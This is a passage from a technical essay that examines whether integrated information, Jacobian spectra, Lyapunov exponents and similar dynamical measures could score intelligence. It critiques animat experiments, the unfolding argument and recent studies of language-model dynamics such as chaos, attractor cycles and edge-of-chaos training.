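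Edlund and colleagues gave each animat six sensors, two motor units and four internal units that could serve as memory. Each animat had to pass through a long series of walls, each with one door. A signal in the doorway showed which way the next door lay, but it disappeared once the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it. The researchers ran 64 experiments, each with a population of 300 over 50,000 generations. The best animat reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, while a hand-written controller reached 93 per cent.

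Across the 64 experiments, the integrated information of the main complex had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the final score. The information that the sensors gave about the next movement had a correlation of only 0.63. Part of the result comes from a split between animats that used the doorway signal and those that didn't. But on average a clean split into two groups can't produce a rank correlation above 0.75, so integration seems to track differences within the groups as well.

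This is impressive, but it doesn't show that feedback was important. Edlund and colleagues used an earlier version of the measure that, like the simple formula, can give a positive score to one unit that merely copies another. They report that the main complex usually consisted of just sensors and motors, and only occasionally included the memory unit. Under later versions of the theory, units at the edge of the system, such as these sensors and motors, can't belong to a complex.

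Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used a stricter version of integrated information that requires feedback. Their animats had two sensors, up to four internal units and two motors, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Because of a gap between the sensors, a block three units wide could trigger both at once, but a narrower block could not. An animat could therefore identify the larger block in Task 1 from a single sensor reading, while the other tasks required more memory. For each task, the researchers evolved 50 separate lineages for 60,000 generations, with 100 animats per generation.

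| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
| Block sizes to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Average final score | 94% | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Lineages with a perfect final score | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, without integration | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Best score without integration | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Average correlation of Φ with score | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

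Integration rose with the demands of the task, as the theory predicted, and in Task 4 all eight lineages that scored above 90 per cent had integrated networks. But high scores were also possible without integration. More than half of the lineages with perfect scores in Task 1 had a Φ of zero, and one lineage's score jumped just as its network lost integration.

Integration did not track performance across tasks either. Animats in Task 4 had a higher average Φ than those in Task 1 but a lower average score. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, the average score fell from 94 to 83 per cent while integration rose. The animats with higher Φ were doing something harder, but in that case Φ reflects how much they had to rely on memory, and a researcher would need to know the task to interpret it.

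*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports a similar result for animats in groups, with lower Φ in the two set-ups where success during evolution didn't depend on other animats.

Albantakis and colleagues explain the pattern by economy, since an animat with only four internal units can do more if those units feed back into one another. They accept that an animat with enough units and enough time could in principle solve any of these tasks with a Φ of zero. The experiments therefore support a link between integration and ability when units are scarce, as they are for an animal, which has to supply its brain with energy. An engineer who can add more units has much less need for feedback.

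### The unfolding argument

The best-known objection to IIT rests on the same fact. An engineer can unfold a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, by building a separate copy of it for each time step. Each copy passes its state to the next copy instead of back to itself, so information flows only forward. The resulting feedforward network gives the same outputs for the same inputs, up to the number of steps it was built for, but its Φ is zero because the later copies have no influence on the earlier ones.

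Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that IIT is not science because it classifies one network as conscious and another as unconscious even though both would say and do the same things, as *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) reports. Researchers judge whether a subject is conscious by what it says and does, so no observation of the two networks' behaviour could show that the theory had classified them correctly. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) draws the same conclusion about any theory that bases consciousness on causal structure without tying that structure to particular behaviour.

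He and colleagues built an exact example with two four-unit networks. In the recurrent one, each unit signals, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other is a chain in which the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before, also with errors. If a tester sets the input and reads the output two steps later, each possible output has the same probability in both networks, so no number of such tests can help tell them apart. But φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain.

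An unfolded network is also far smaller than Block's look-up table. A recurrent network of 1,000 units that runs for an hour at 100 steps a second takes 360,000 steps, so its unfolded version needs roughly 360 million units. People have built neural networks with many more weights than that. The unfolded network's size grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, so Shieber's size argument doesn't rule it out. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward twins that are no larger than the original system.

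### What the defenders reply

The theory's defenders accept the example but deny that it is a problem. *Consciousness* (2014), a defence of IIT, says that a feedforward system that copied the human brain's behaviour could pass the Turing test with a Φ of zero. It treats behaviour as a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but not in a machine built to copy their behaviour. This resembles Maudlin's point about fake fruit.

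Albantakis and Tononi also think the theory has support that doesn't come from behaviour. They start from what experience is like and look for a causal structure that accounts for every feature of it. If they find one, they argue, nothing more is needed to explain the experience. Behaviour isn't the only evidence of experience, because a person knows she has experiences without observing what she does.

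He and colleagues add that recording a single interior unit easily distinguishes the two networks, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. They conclude that behaviour alone can't decide between the two, although other experiments can. This is a good answer to the objection that claims about φ are untestable. But a recording can show which network has the higher φ without showing that φ has anything to do with consciousness.

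### What follows for intelligence

A purely structural measure of intelligence is harder to defend than one of consciousness, because the best defense of the latter relies on people's direct access to their own experience. People find out how intelligent they are mostly by seeing what they can work out. If an unfolded network solves every problem that the original solves, someone who calls it less intelligent can't appeal to a missing inner experience, and pointing out that it lacks feedback only restates the measure.

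Block's lookup table seems unintelligent because it works nothing out. But the unfolded network goes through the same steps as the original, in the same order and with the same intermediate results. The only difference is that each step uses a new set of units. Even someone who accepts Block's psychologism therefore has little reason to rate the two networks' intelligence differently. The unfolding argument thus counts against Φ as a measure of intelligence more than against the structural view itself.

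The unfolding argument also counts against Chae's relaxation rates. When a recurrent network cycles forever, as in the example with eigenvalues of size 1, a small disturbance never fades. In the unfolded version, the same disturbance passes from each copy to the next and is gone after the last one. The unfolded network's Jacobian has only zero eigenvalues, so the network has no slow modes, even though it produces the same outputs by the same steps.

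The one real difference in what the two networks can do is that the unfolded network stops when it runs out of copies, while the original can carry on. A tester can detect this from outside by giving both networks a longer problem. Feedback therefore lets a system of fixed size handle problems of any length, much as Choi's carrying rule handles numbers too long for the adding chip. It is reasonable to look for feedback in a system that needs this ability, but the two units that copy each other also have feedback, along with 2 bits of integrated information, and they only swap states.

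## Why are the internal dynamics of a deep network hard to measure?

A language model resembles both the recurrent network and the unfolded network in the unfolding argument. Within one pass, information only moves forward from layer to layer, as in the unfolded network. But each token the model outputs becomes input to the next pass, so the model does have feedback over a whole answer. Which description fits depends on what counts as a time step.

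### Three kinds of time

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three "clocks":

depth: new activations = activations + what layer number ℓ adds to them

generation: new text = text + one more token

training: new weights = weights − a small step that reduces the error

Each generation step includes a full pass through the layers, and training changes the weights used in both. A finished model's weights are fixed, so training is not part of its present dynamics. An assessor who wants to know how the system's state changes while it answers a question has to choose between tracking it from layer to layer and tracking it from one generation step to the next.

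The trouble with depth is that every layer has its own weights. Turing's clicking wheel follows the same rule at every click, but a transformer applies its first rule once, then its second rule once, and so on. Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same rule applies over and over. Consider two layers that act on a pair of numbers:

layer 1: new x = 0, new y = 2 × x

layer 2: new x = 2 × y, new y = 0

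Each layer's eigenvalues are all 0, and applying either layer twice in a row turns any input into zeros. But applying layer 1 and then layer 2 quadruples a disturbance of (1, 0), which becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0). This growth can't be predicted from the eigenvalues of the separate layers.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they altered these matrices while keeping every eigenvalue the same, the effective number of directions in which a disturbance survives through all the layers rose from about 7 to about 45.

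Generation doesn't have this problem, because every pass uses the same weights. Between passes, though, the software chooses a token, and that choice isn't smooth. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 and "no" 0.499, and the software always takes the likelier token. Shifting 0.0005 of probability from "yes" to "no" leaves the choice the same, but shifting 0.002 changes it. The derivative of the chosen token is zero everywhere except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. Most software also picks tokens partly at random, so the same state can lead to different words.

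In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without randomness on pairs of prompts whose numerical representations differed very slightly. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical words, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs separated almost at once. Someone who had stopped measuring before that token would have wrongly concluded that disturbances die out.

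Farid mentions that one way to get a smooth system is to feed back an average of all the possible tokens, weighted by probability, instead of a single token. This makes the mathematics much easier, but no text contains a token that is half "yes" and half "no", so the results apply to a somewhat different system.

### What counts as the state?

A system's state has to contain everything that determines what it does next, apart from new input and chance. The activation at the latest token, whose path many studies plot, doesn't contain all of this. Suppose two long prompts differ only in the code to a safe, given on the first page. At a full stop on the third page, the latest activations could be nearly the same for both prompts. If the next sentence requires the code, the model gets it by attending to the first page.

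For every token, each layer of a language model computes and stores a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later positions, and a value, which holds the information passed to those positions. The stored keys and values, together with the newest token, determine the probabilities of what follows. Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single hidden vector can't serve as the state, and compare language models to delay systems, whose next step depends on a stretch of their past. Their distance measurements use a sliding window of 16 tokens, which helps with noise but leaves out most of a context of up to 3,096 tokens.

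For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that runs on a laptop, the store for 1,024 tokens contains

12 layers × 2 × 768 numbers × 1,024 tokens ≈ 18.9 million numbers

The 2 is for one key and one value. The Jacobian has one entry for each number's effect on every number. That comes to 18.9 million squared, or about 3.6 × 10^14 entries. At two bytes per entry, it would fill about 700 terabytes and describe the model at only one moment in one text.

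The text itself is a much smaller description of the same state, since anyone with the weights can recompute all the keys and values from it. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens takes up only two kilobytes. But a token can't change by a small amount, so this description has no Jacobian. The Jacobian of the keys and values mostly describes changes that no text could cause, because almost any small change to those 18.9 million numbers gives a combination that doesn't correspond to any sequence of tokens. It isn't clear which of the two descriptions a theory of internal dynamics is supposed to be about.

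### Estimating a matrix that nobody can store

Researchers can learn some things about a matrix without writing it down. The basic tool is the Jacobian-vector product, which is the network's response to a small push in a chosen direction. Researchers can approximate it by running the network with and without the push and dividing the difference between the results by the size of the push. Standard software computes it exactly, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Recovering the whole matrix for GPT-2 small would take 18.9 million of these products, but a few dozen are enough to find the direction that the network stretches most.

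Power iteration estimates the Jacobian's leading singular value, which is the most a single step can enlarge a push, whatever direction the push ends up in. Both layers in the example with zero eigenvalues therefore have a leading singular value of 2. The method starts with a random push, sends it forward through the Jacobian and back through its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), rescales it, and repeats. If the Jacobian stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, each round trip multiplies the push's components in those directions by 9 and 1. After three rounds, a push that began equally divided between them is 729 to 1 in favour of the first, whose stretch factor of 3 is the leading singular value. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds for the attention step, whose full matrix would not fit in memory.

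Over several steps, the corresponding quantity is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

Λ = ln(largest possible growth of a small push over K steps) ÷ K

If some push can grow eightfold over 12 layers, Λ is ln 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.17 per layer. In classical dynamics, the exponent is the limit of this value as K goes to infinity. Farid points out that transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, so only the finite version makes sense for depth. Activations also usually grow from layer to layer, and Farid subtracts that growth to avoid mistaking it for sensitivity.

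A researcher who wants the complete spectrum has to study a smaller piece of the network's state. Fernando and Guitchounts follow the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3.1 8B carries from layer to layer at one position, for which a Jacobian has only 17 million entries. This leaves out any effect a disturbance has through other positions. Farid keeps all the positions but limits the context to 16 tokens and estimates only the leading singular values. Researchers also can't make the disturbance arbitrarily small in practice. Jaca and colleagues found that below a certain size, rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic swamped it.

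W_slow, the share of relaxation rates close to zero, is harder to measure than any of these. It depends on how the eigenvalues are distributed, especially those of size just below 1, but power iteration finds only the largest stretch.

### One network in different units

Even a perfect measurement may depend on how one writes the network down. Take a chain of two units, each of which turns negative numbers into zero (a function known as ReLU):

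h = max(0, 2 × x)

y = max(0, 3 × h)

Now multiply the first weight by ten and divide the second by ten:

h = max(0, 20 × x)

y = max(0, 0.3 × h)

When x = 1, the hidden activation h is 2 in the original and 20 in the copy, but both output 6, and their outputs match for every other x. The variance of h across inputs is 100 times larger in the copy. The second unit amplifies a disturbance threefold in the original and shrinks it to less than a third in the copy, so a researcher who examined only that unit could report either growth or decay, depending on the version. The slope from x to y is 6 in both versions, and h is above zero for the same inputs.

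Transformer weights can be rescaled in the same way. In the type of feed-forward block that Jaca and colleagues analyse, one weight matrix, W_up, enters as a plain multiplication, and another, W_down, multiplies the result. Multiplying W_up by ten and dividing W_down by ten therefore leaves the block's output unchanged. Jaca and colleagues note that the weight matrices have norms (overall sizes) above 1 in every layer, and take this as a sign that the block can amplify disturbances. But rescaling could bring the norm of W_up below 1 without changing what the block does, so that norm alone can't show whether the block amplifies disturbances. Rescaling doesn't affect their direct measurements of the whole block's Jacobian.

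Curved coordinates can also change W_slow itself. In the two-variable version of Chae's equation with a rotation speed of 2, both relaxation rates are 1 when x and y describe the state. When distance from the origin and angle describe the same state, the rates are 2 and 0, because the distance returns to its target after a disturbance while a shift in the angle persists. With a small cutoff, W_slow is therefore 0 in x and y but one half in distance and angle.

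The table below shows which quantities stay the same under which changes, for a system that applies the same rule in the same coordinates at every step. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

| Quantity | Rotated axes | Some axes stretched | Curved coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the activations | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Singular values of the Jacobian | Same | Change | Change |
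| Eigenvalues along a moving trajectory | Same | Same | Change |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | Same | Same | Same |
| Long-run Lyapunov exponents | Same | Same | Same, if the stretching is limited |
| Response of the output to the input | Same | Same | Same |

The internal quantities that best survive a change of coordinates are not defined for a transformer's layers, because they require the same rule to be applied repeatedly. A finite-time exponent is only a partial substitute, since stretching one axis tenfold can change it by up to ln 10 ÷ K, where K is the number of steps or layers. Over 12,000 steps that is 0.0002 per step, which hardly matters, but over 12 layers it is 0.19 per layer, more than the whole exponent in the example above.

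Even eigenvalues change if each layer can have its own units, as in the ReLU chain. Transformers limit this freedom somewhat because each layer adds its output to its input (a skip connection), which only makes sense if all the layers share the same units.

The same question arises when measuring distances between states. Jaca and colleagues say that no standard distance exists for hidden states, and they tried several. The same pair of trajectories drifted apart gradually by some measures and separated suddenly by others.

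### Inputs, access and boundaries

Because a network's Jacobian depends on its input, researchers average over many inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts used 1,000 text samples, and Farid used eight prompts. Averaging the Jacobians before computing eigenvalues can give a different result from computing the eigenvalues for each input first. Suppose a system whose state is a single number multiplies disturbances by 1 on half its inputs and by −1 on the rest. The eigenvalue has size 1 on every input, so disturbances persist, but the average Jacobian is 0, which would imply that they vanish immediately. Fernando and Guitchounts' figure of about 98 per cent for rotating modes comes from average Jacobians, so it may not hold for individual texts.

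It also isn't obvious which inputs to average an internal measure over. A model might have quite different dynamics when it proves a theorem and when it replies to a greeting, so anyone who averages over prompts has to decide how much each kind should count. Legg and Hutter had to make the same sort of decision about environments for their behavioral measure, universal intelligence.

Outsiders can't make these measurements on models such as GPT-6 Astra, because Jacobian-vector products require the weights, which the developers don't publish. The studies discussed here use models with public weights, most of them small. The developers of closed models could run the same analyses, but other researchers would have to trust the reported results or get access to the weights.

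Many current systems also search the web, run programs and keep notes in files, so it is unclear where the system ends. A note the model wrote an hour ago can determine its next action just as a stored key can. Suppose GPT-2 small had a one-gigabyte file of two-byte numbers, each of which stayed the same until it was rewritten. The file would hold 500 million numbers, compared with 18.9 million in the keys and values. If an assessor counted the file as part of the state, at least 96 per cent of the state would be lasting memory, whatever network was attached.

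### What would W_slow mean for a transformer?

Chae's criterion for superintelligence assumes continuous time, a single law of motion, an average over an infinitely long trajectory, and a size N that grows without limit, although he calls it independent of architecture. An appendix to the same paper describes transformers as discrete, feedforward across layers and externally clocked, which conflicts with most of these assumptions.

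Applying the criterion to generation, with the keys and values as the state, gives a W_slow that depends only on how the software stores them. Suppose the store has a fixed 1,024 slots. Each new token fills one slot and leaves the other 1,023 unchanged. The new keys and values depend on older ones only in lower layers, because a layer computes its keys and values before its own attention step. The Jacobian is therefore triangular if the numbers are listed layer by layer, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. These are 1 for every number that stays and 0 for every number in the slot being filled. In a system that moves in steps, an eigenvalue μ has a relaxation rate of −ln|μ|, so an eigenvalue of 1 has a rate of zero. W_slow is therefore 1,023 ÷ 1,024, or 99.9 per cent.

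The same store can also be arranged as a sliding window, in which every entry moves along one place at each step and the oldest drops out. This is how Jaca and colleagues describe the update. No number stays in its own place, so every diagonal entry is 0, every eigenvalue is 0, and W_slow is 0. As long as the text fits in the window, the two arrangements hold the same keys and values and produce the same words. Neither result depends on the weights, so an untrained network would get the same two scores. The zeros are also very sensitive to tiny changes. Joining the ends of a chain of 1,024 places with a connection of strength 10^−16, about the size of a rounding error, would give all 1,024 eigenvalues a size of 0.96.

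Chae applies his theory to depth instead. In *Cognitive Field Theory* he takes a transformer's relaxation rates directly from the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* justifies looking at single layers on the grounds that attention connects all the positions in the text, so one layer is already a collective system, and later layers reorganise its output. That is a fair reason to study a layer's Jacobian, but the eigenvalues still aren't decay rates, because the model applies each layer once before moving to a different one. They show how quickly a disturbance would fade if the model applied the same layer repeatedly. Some experimental designs do this, and the theory would suit them better.

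A layer's eigenvalues can be converted into rates in more than one way. The stepwise rule gives an eigenvalue μ the rate −ln|μ|. Many researchers instead treat a layer as one step in an approximation to continuous motion, which gives a rate of 1 minus the real part of μ. For μ = 0.6 + 0.8i, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the same mode counts as slow under the first rule and fast under the second. The two rules nearly agree when μ is a real number close to 1, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that most eigenvalues are not real.

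The long average also fails, because there are too few layers to average over. At Chae's cutoff of 0.02, applied here per layer, a disturbance takes about 35 layers to halve, but GPT-2 small has only 12.

Skip connections also produce slow modes on their own. A layer that adds nothing to its input passes every disturbance on unchanged, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and its W_slow is 100 per cent. Fernando and Guitchounts examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, before training and found that its eigenvalues clustered near 1 beyond the first layer. A high count of slow modes could therefore mean that a layer barely changes its input.

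Many transformers, including GPT-2, don't meet the other half of the criterion, which is that overall activity be strongly stabilised. Before each attention or feed-forward step, these models rescale the incoming numbers to a standard size, so the step's result doesn't depend on how large they were. The skip connection then adds the original numbers to that result at full size. Making every number at one position 1 per cent larger therefore leaves the step's result unchanged, and the skip connection passes on the whole increase. Jaca and colleagues describe the same mechanism. This is the one disturbance that Chae's criterion requires to fade quickly, but its eigenvalue is exactly 1 and its relaxation rate is zero. The increase does little harm, because later steps add more numbers on top of it and a final rescaling discards the overall size before the model chooses a word.

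The remaining requirement is that W_slow stay above zero as N grows. A transformer can grow in width, depth or context length. A longer context increases N without changing the weights, and with fixed slots it pushes W_slow towards 100 per cent. Increasing width or depth means training a new network, so a trend across the Pythia models, which come in several sizes, compares different networks rather than following one system as it grows.

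## What have dynamical measurements of language models found?

Several research groups have measured how language models' internal activity changes as they generate text, though it is difficult to decide what counts as time and state. Most used small models and compared different ways of running the same model. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) comes closest to an internal score for good thinking. It combines two measures from brain research into a single number for GPT-2-medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019.

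### A score borrowed from brain research

Ugail and Howard ran the model 15 times in each of five conditions. In the structured reasoning condition, they asked it for a proof, a plan or the solution to a puzzle. In the repetition condition, they asked it to repeat a word or phrase. In the other three, they used the reasoning prompts but disturbed the model. In one, they raised the temperature, so that the software picked unlikely tokens more often. In another, they removed 12 of the 16 attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier tokens, from each of the top four layers. In the last, they added random noise to the weights of those layers.

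Every run produced exactly 256 tokens. At each token, the researchers recorded 128 activations, 32 from each of four layers, which gave them 128 signals that vary over the text.

The first measure is the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how long a signal's fluctuations persist. Researchers estimate it by keeping a running total of the signal's deviations from its average and measuring how far the total strays from a straight line within windows of different lengths. If H is 0.5, as for pure noise, the total strays twice as far in a window four times as long. If H is 0.72, it strays about 2.7 times as far, because upward deviations tend to follow upward ones.

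Recordings from people who are awake typically give an H between 0.6 and 0.8, so Ugail and Howard reward runs for being close to 0.7:

tuned H = e^(−(H − 0.7)² ÷ 0.045)

They call this target a heuristic, since nobody knows what value a transformer ought to have.

The second measure is metastability, which they define as variation in how closely the signals stay in step. They filter each of the 128 signals to keep only cycles lasting about 7 to 20 tokens, and represent its position in the cycle as the direction of a clock hand of length 1. At each token, they average the 128 hands. The average has length 1 if all the hands point the same way and is close to 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions. Metastability, M, is the standard deviation of this length over the text.

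The final score gives the two measures equal weight:

score = ½ × (tuned H, standardised) + ½ × (M, standardised)

A run's standardised score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of all 75 runs, so adding a sixth condition would change every run's score.

| Condition | H | Tuned H | M | Score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
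| Noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |

Structured reasoning ranked first of the five conditions, but only its difference from noisy sampling remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Differences between conditions explained 18 per cent of the variation between runs.

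The published figures are also inconsistent. The scores for reasoning and repetition differ by 0.986, and the standard errors in the table imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 7.9, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48. The two conditions are clearly distinct if the table is right, but the reported t-statistic leaves open the possibility that they aren't.

### What does the score respond to?

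The metastability figures for the five conditions, all between 0.039 and 0.041, look like noise. If 128 clock hands point in independent random directions, the length of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.463 ÷ √128, or 0.041. This calculation follows from the definition of metastability but isn't in the paper. There could still be small real differences between the conditions, but these figures are no evidence that the signals were coordinating.

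The Hurst exponents are a little better. With windows as short as the ones used here, 4 to 32 tokens, the method overestimates persistence and gives pure noise a value of about 0.57 instead of 0.5, but 0.72 is still well above that. The tuned H is a problem because it partly measures how much the runs in a condition varied. Noisy sampling has an average H of 0.691, which is closer to the target of 0.7 than the 0.721 of structured reasoning, yet its tuned H is lower. This can only happen if individual noisy runs were further from the target, some above it and some below.

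Ugail and Howard controlled the length of the text but not its other statistics. The repetition condition used a temperature of 0.7, reasoning 1.0 and noisy sampling 2.5, so the conditions differed in vocabulary, predictability and rhythm. A reader could distinguish a page of "hello hello hello" from an attempted proof without any internal measurements. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this and recommend comparing prompts whose outputs are equally unpredictable. It would also help to check whether the internal score separates the conditions any better than a simple measure of the text alone, such as its compressed size.

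The damaged networks have this problem too, even though the damage was internal. The researchers damaged only layers 20 to 23 and recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones, so the damage could affect the recorded activations only by changing which tokens the model produced. If the damaged and intact networks had written the same text in response to the same prompt, their recordings would have been identical. The same is true of all five conditions, because the weights up to layer 10 were the same throughout. H and M are therefore elaborate statistics of the prompt and the text, computed using the lower layers of GPT-2.

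They could still have some value, since a text can contain subtle signs of how its writer was working. But this experiment can't show that two systems with the same outputs differ inside, which is what the structural view is about. A fairer test would give the intact and damaged networks the same fixed text to read and record from the damaged layers.

The label "structured reasoning" also describes what the prompts asked for more than what the model did. Ugail and Howard didn't check whether any of the proofs were correct, and they say the score's relevance to task performance hasn't yet been established. A small model from 2019 may well have answered a request for a proof with fluent nonsense. Ugail and Howard also drew the prompts for each condition at random from a set of only ten, so at least five of every 15 runs repeated a prompt, which makes the runs less independent than the statistics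 assume.

The ranking depended partly on which signals were used. It mostly held with a random quarter or half of them, but not with only those from the two earliest layers, where the network with missing attention heads scored 0.444 and the intact one 0.196.

### Sensitivity during step-by-step reasoning

Jaca and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance to a reasoning model's prompt usually had no visible effect until it changed a token. They consider this sensitivity a sign of chaos, in which small disturbances grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds. However, the distance between the runs with and without the disturbance grew in jumps, so an exponential curve usually fitted it badly. They therefore recommend counting the tokens before the two runs first differ.

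Their most informative experiment limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the disturbance could not spread and the runs never separated. With very short windows, the runs separated almost at once. With medium windows, they never separated, because the model wrote enough identical text that the disturbed prompt fell outside the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the runs separated after a delay.

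This shows that attention carries the disturbance forward, and why stability is a poor guide to quality. The medium-window model was stable because it had lost access to the question. If a model can still use its prompt on page three, the prompt can also disrupt its output there.

Within a single pass, a disturbance grew over the first few layers, held steady through the middle and shrank towards the end, where Jaca and colleagues think the model is settling on its next word. A second model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct, showed much the same pattern.

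They also plotted when a run returned to a state close to an earlier one. In the plots for states after the last layer, two parts of a run stayed similar for short stretches and then separated, as in well-known chaotic systems. Some plots had regular stripes, which corresponded to numbered lists and repeated templates in the text. This internal pattern was therefore already visible in the output, as in Ugail and Howard's repetition condition.

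The paper measures no task accuracy and doesn't give the number of prompts or pairs. Its two sample prompts are for essays, one on interstellar travel and one on childhood and personality, and two differently worded essays might be equally good. Testing whether separated runs still reach the same solution to a mathematical problem would be more revealing. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that regions where disturbances grow between layers may correspond to creativity and divergent thinking, but describes its evidence as preliminary. Sensitivity alone can hardly be enough for intelligence, since a double pendulum is chaotic too.

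### Loops and cycles

Language models can also get stuck. Farid studied repetition loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, using the logit gap, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for the token that continues the loop and for the best alternative. The odds of picking the alternative instead are

e^(−gap ÷ temperature)

With a gap of 5 and a temperature of 1, the odds are about 1 in 148, and doubling the temperature raises them to about 1 in 12. Farid found that the gap widens as a loop continues and then levels off, and that larger models need a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop. Treating easy escape as a sign of intelligence would therefore rank the smaller models higher.

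In one case, Farid connects these dynamics with task performance. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, answered the most school mathematics problems within a fixed token budget at a temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, it kept reworking the same step until the budget ran out. Getting stuck clearly hurt its performance, but the weights were the same at every temperature, so the difference came from the temperature setting.

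Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a gentler kind of loop. They asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. There are a great many ways to reword most sentences, but the models soon began alternating between two similar versions. The researchers measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

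periodicity = 1 − average edit distance

The edit distance is the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. A model that returned to exactly the same sentence every second round would have a periodicity of 1. For comparison, an ordinary paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its source, which corresponds to 0.32 on the periodicity scale.

| Model | Periodicity in English |
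|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.60 |

The cycle is hard to break. It persisted when Wang and colleagues switched among four models or four prompts from round to round. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's periodicity from 0.80 to 0.67 on longer passages. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text had little effect, and swapping words around had more.

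Wang and colleagues say the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible, so the previous version is always a good paraphrase of the current one. They found the same pattern in other reversible tasks, including translating back and forth, where a two-step cycle is unsurprising. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the cycle depends as much on the task as on the model. A person who had to reword one sentence 15 times might also start alternating between two versions.

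This study's main measurements all use the models' text rather than their activations, so they measure behaviour. The study compares several models, but the results don't vary consistently with model size. Llama-3-70B cycles less than the smaller Llama model, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini cycle nearly the same amount.

### Training at the edge of chaos

In 1990 the computer scientist Christopher Langton proposed that systems on the border between order and chaos are best at computation. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a version of this idea applies to training data by training separate copies of GPT-2 on cellular automata.

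An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 256 (2^8) possible rules. Some rules produce a blank row, some produce repeating or random-looking patterns, and a few produce intricate structures that move and collide.

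Zhang and colleagues trained each model to predict the output of one rule. They then froze its internal layers, trained only new input and output layers, and tested it on other tasks. They compared the results with the complexity of the rule's output, which they estimated by counting the distinct patterns in it.

| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.73 |
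| Hard pattern puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.39 |
| Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps | Speed of learning | 0.63 |
| Predicting chess moves | Accuracy | 0.44 |

Models trained on complex rules generally did better. Shuffling the rows removed much of the benefit on the easy puzzles, so the models were learning something from how the automaton changed over time. Zhang and colleagues also describe a "sweet spot" of complexity, because some chaotic rules gave poor results on the harder tasks. The correlations don't show such a peak, since they only measure whether performance rises with complexity. The evidence for a peak comes from a handful of rules, such as 105, 146 and 150.

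The chaos in the title refers to the training data, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the networks themselves were near a critical point. They measured how strongly each model attended to the last ten rows, although the latest row is enough to predict the next one. Models trained on more complex rules attended to these rows more, with a correlation of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this reliance on history explains why these models are better at new tasks.

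The reported correlations can't establish that attention is correlated with success on the hard puzzles. If attention correlates with complexity at 0.66, and complexity with success at 0.39, the correlation between attention and success could be anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.95. Comparing attention with success directly would have settled the question and provided the kind of evidence an internal measure needs.

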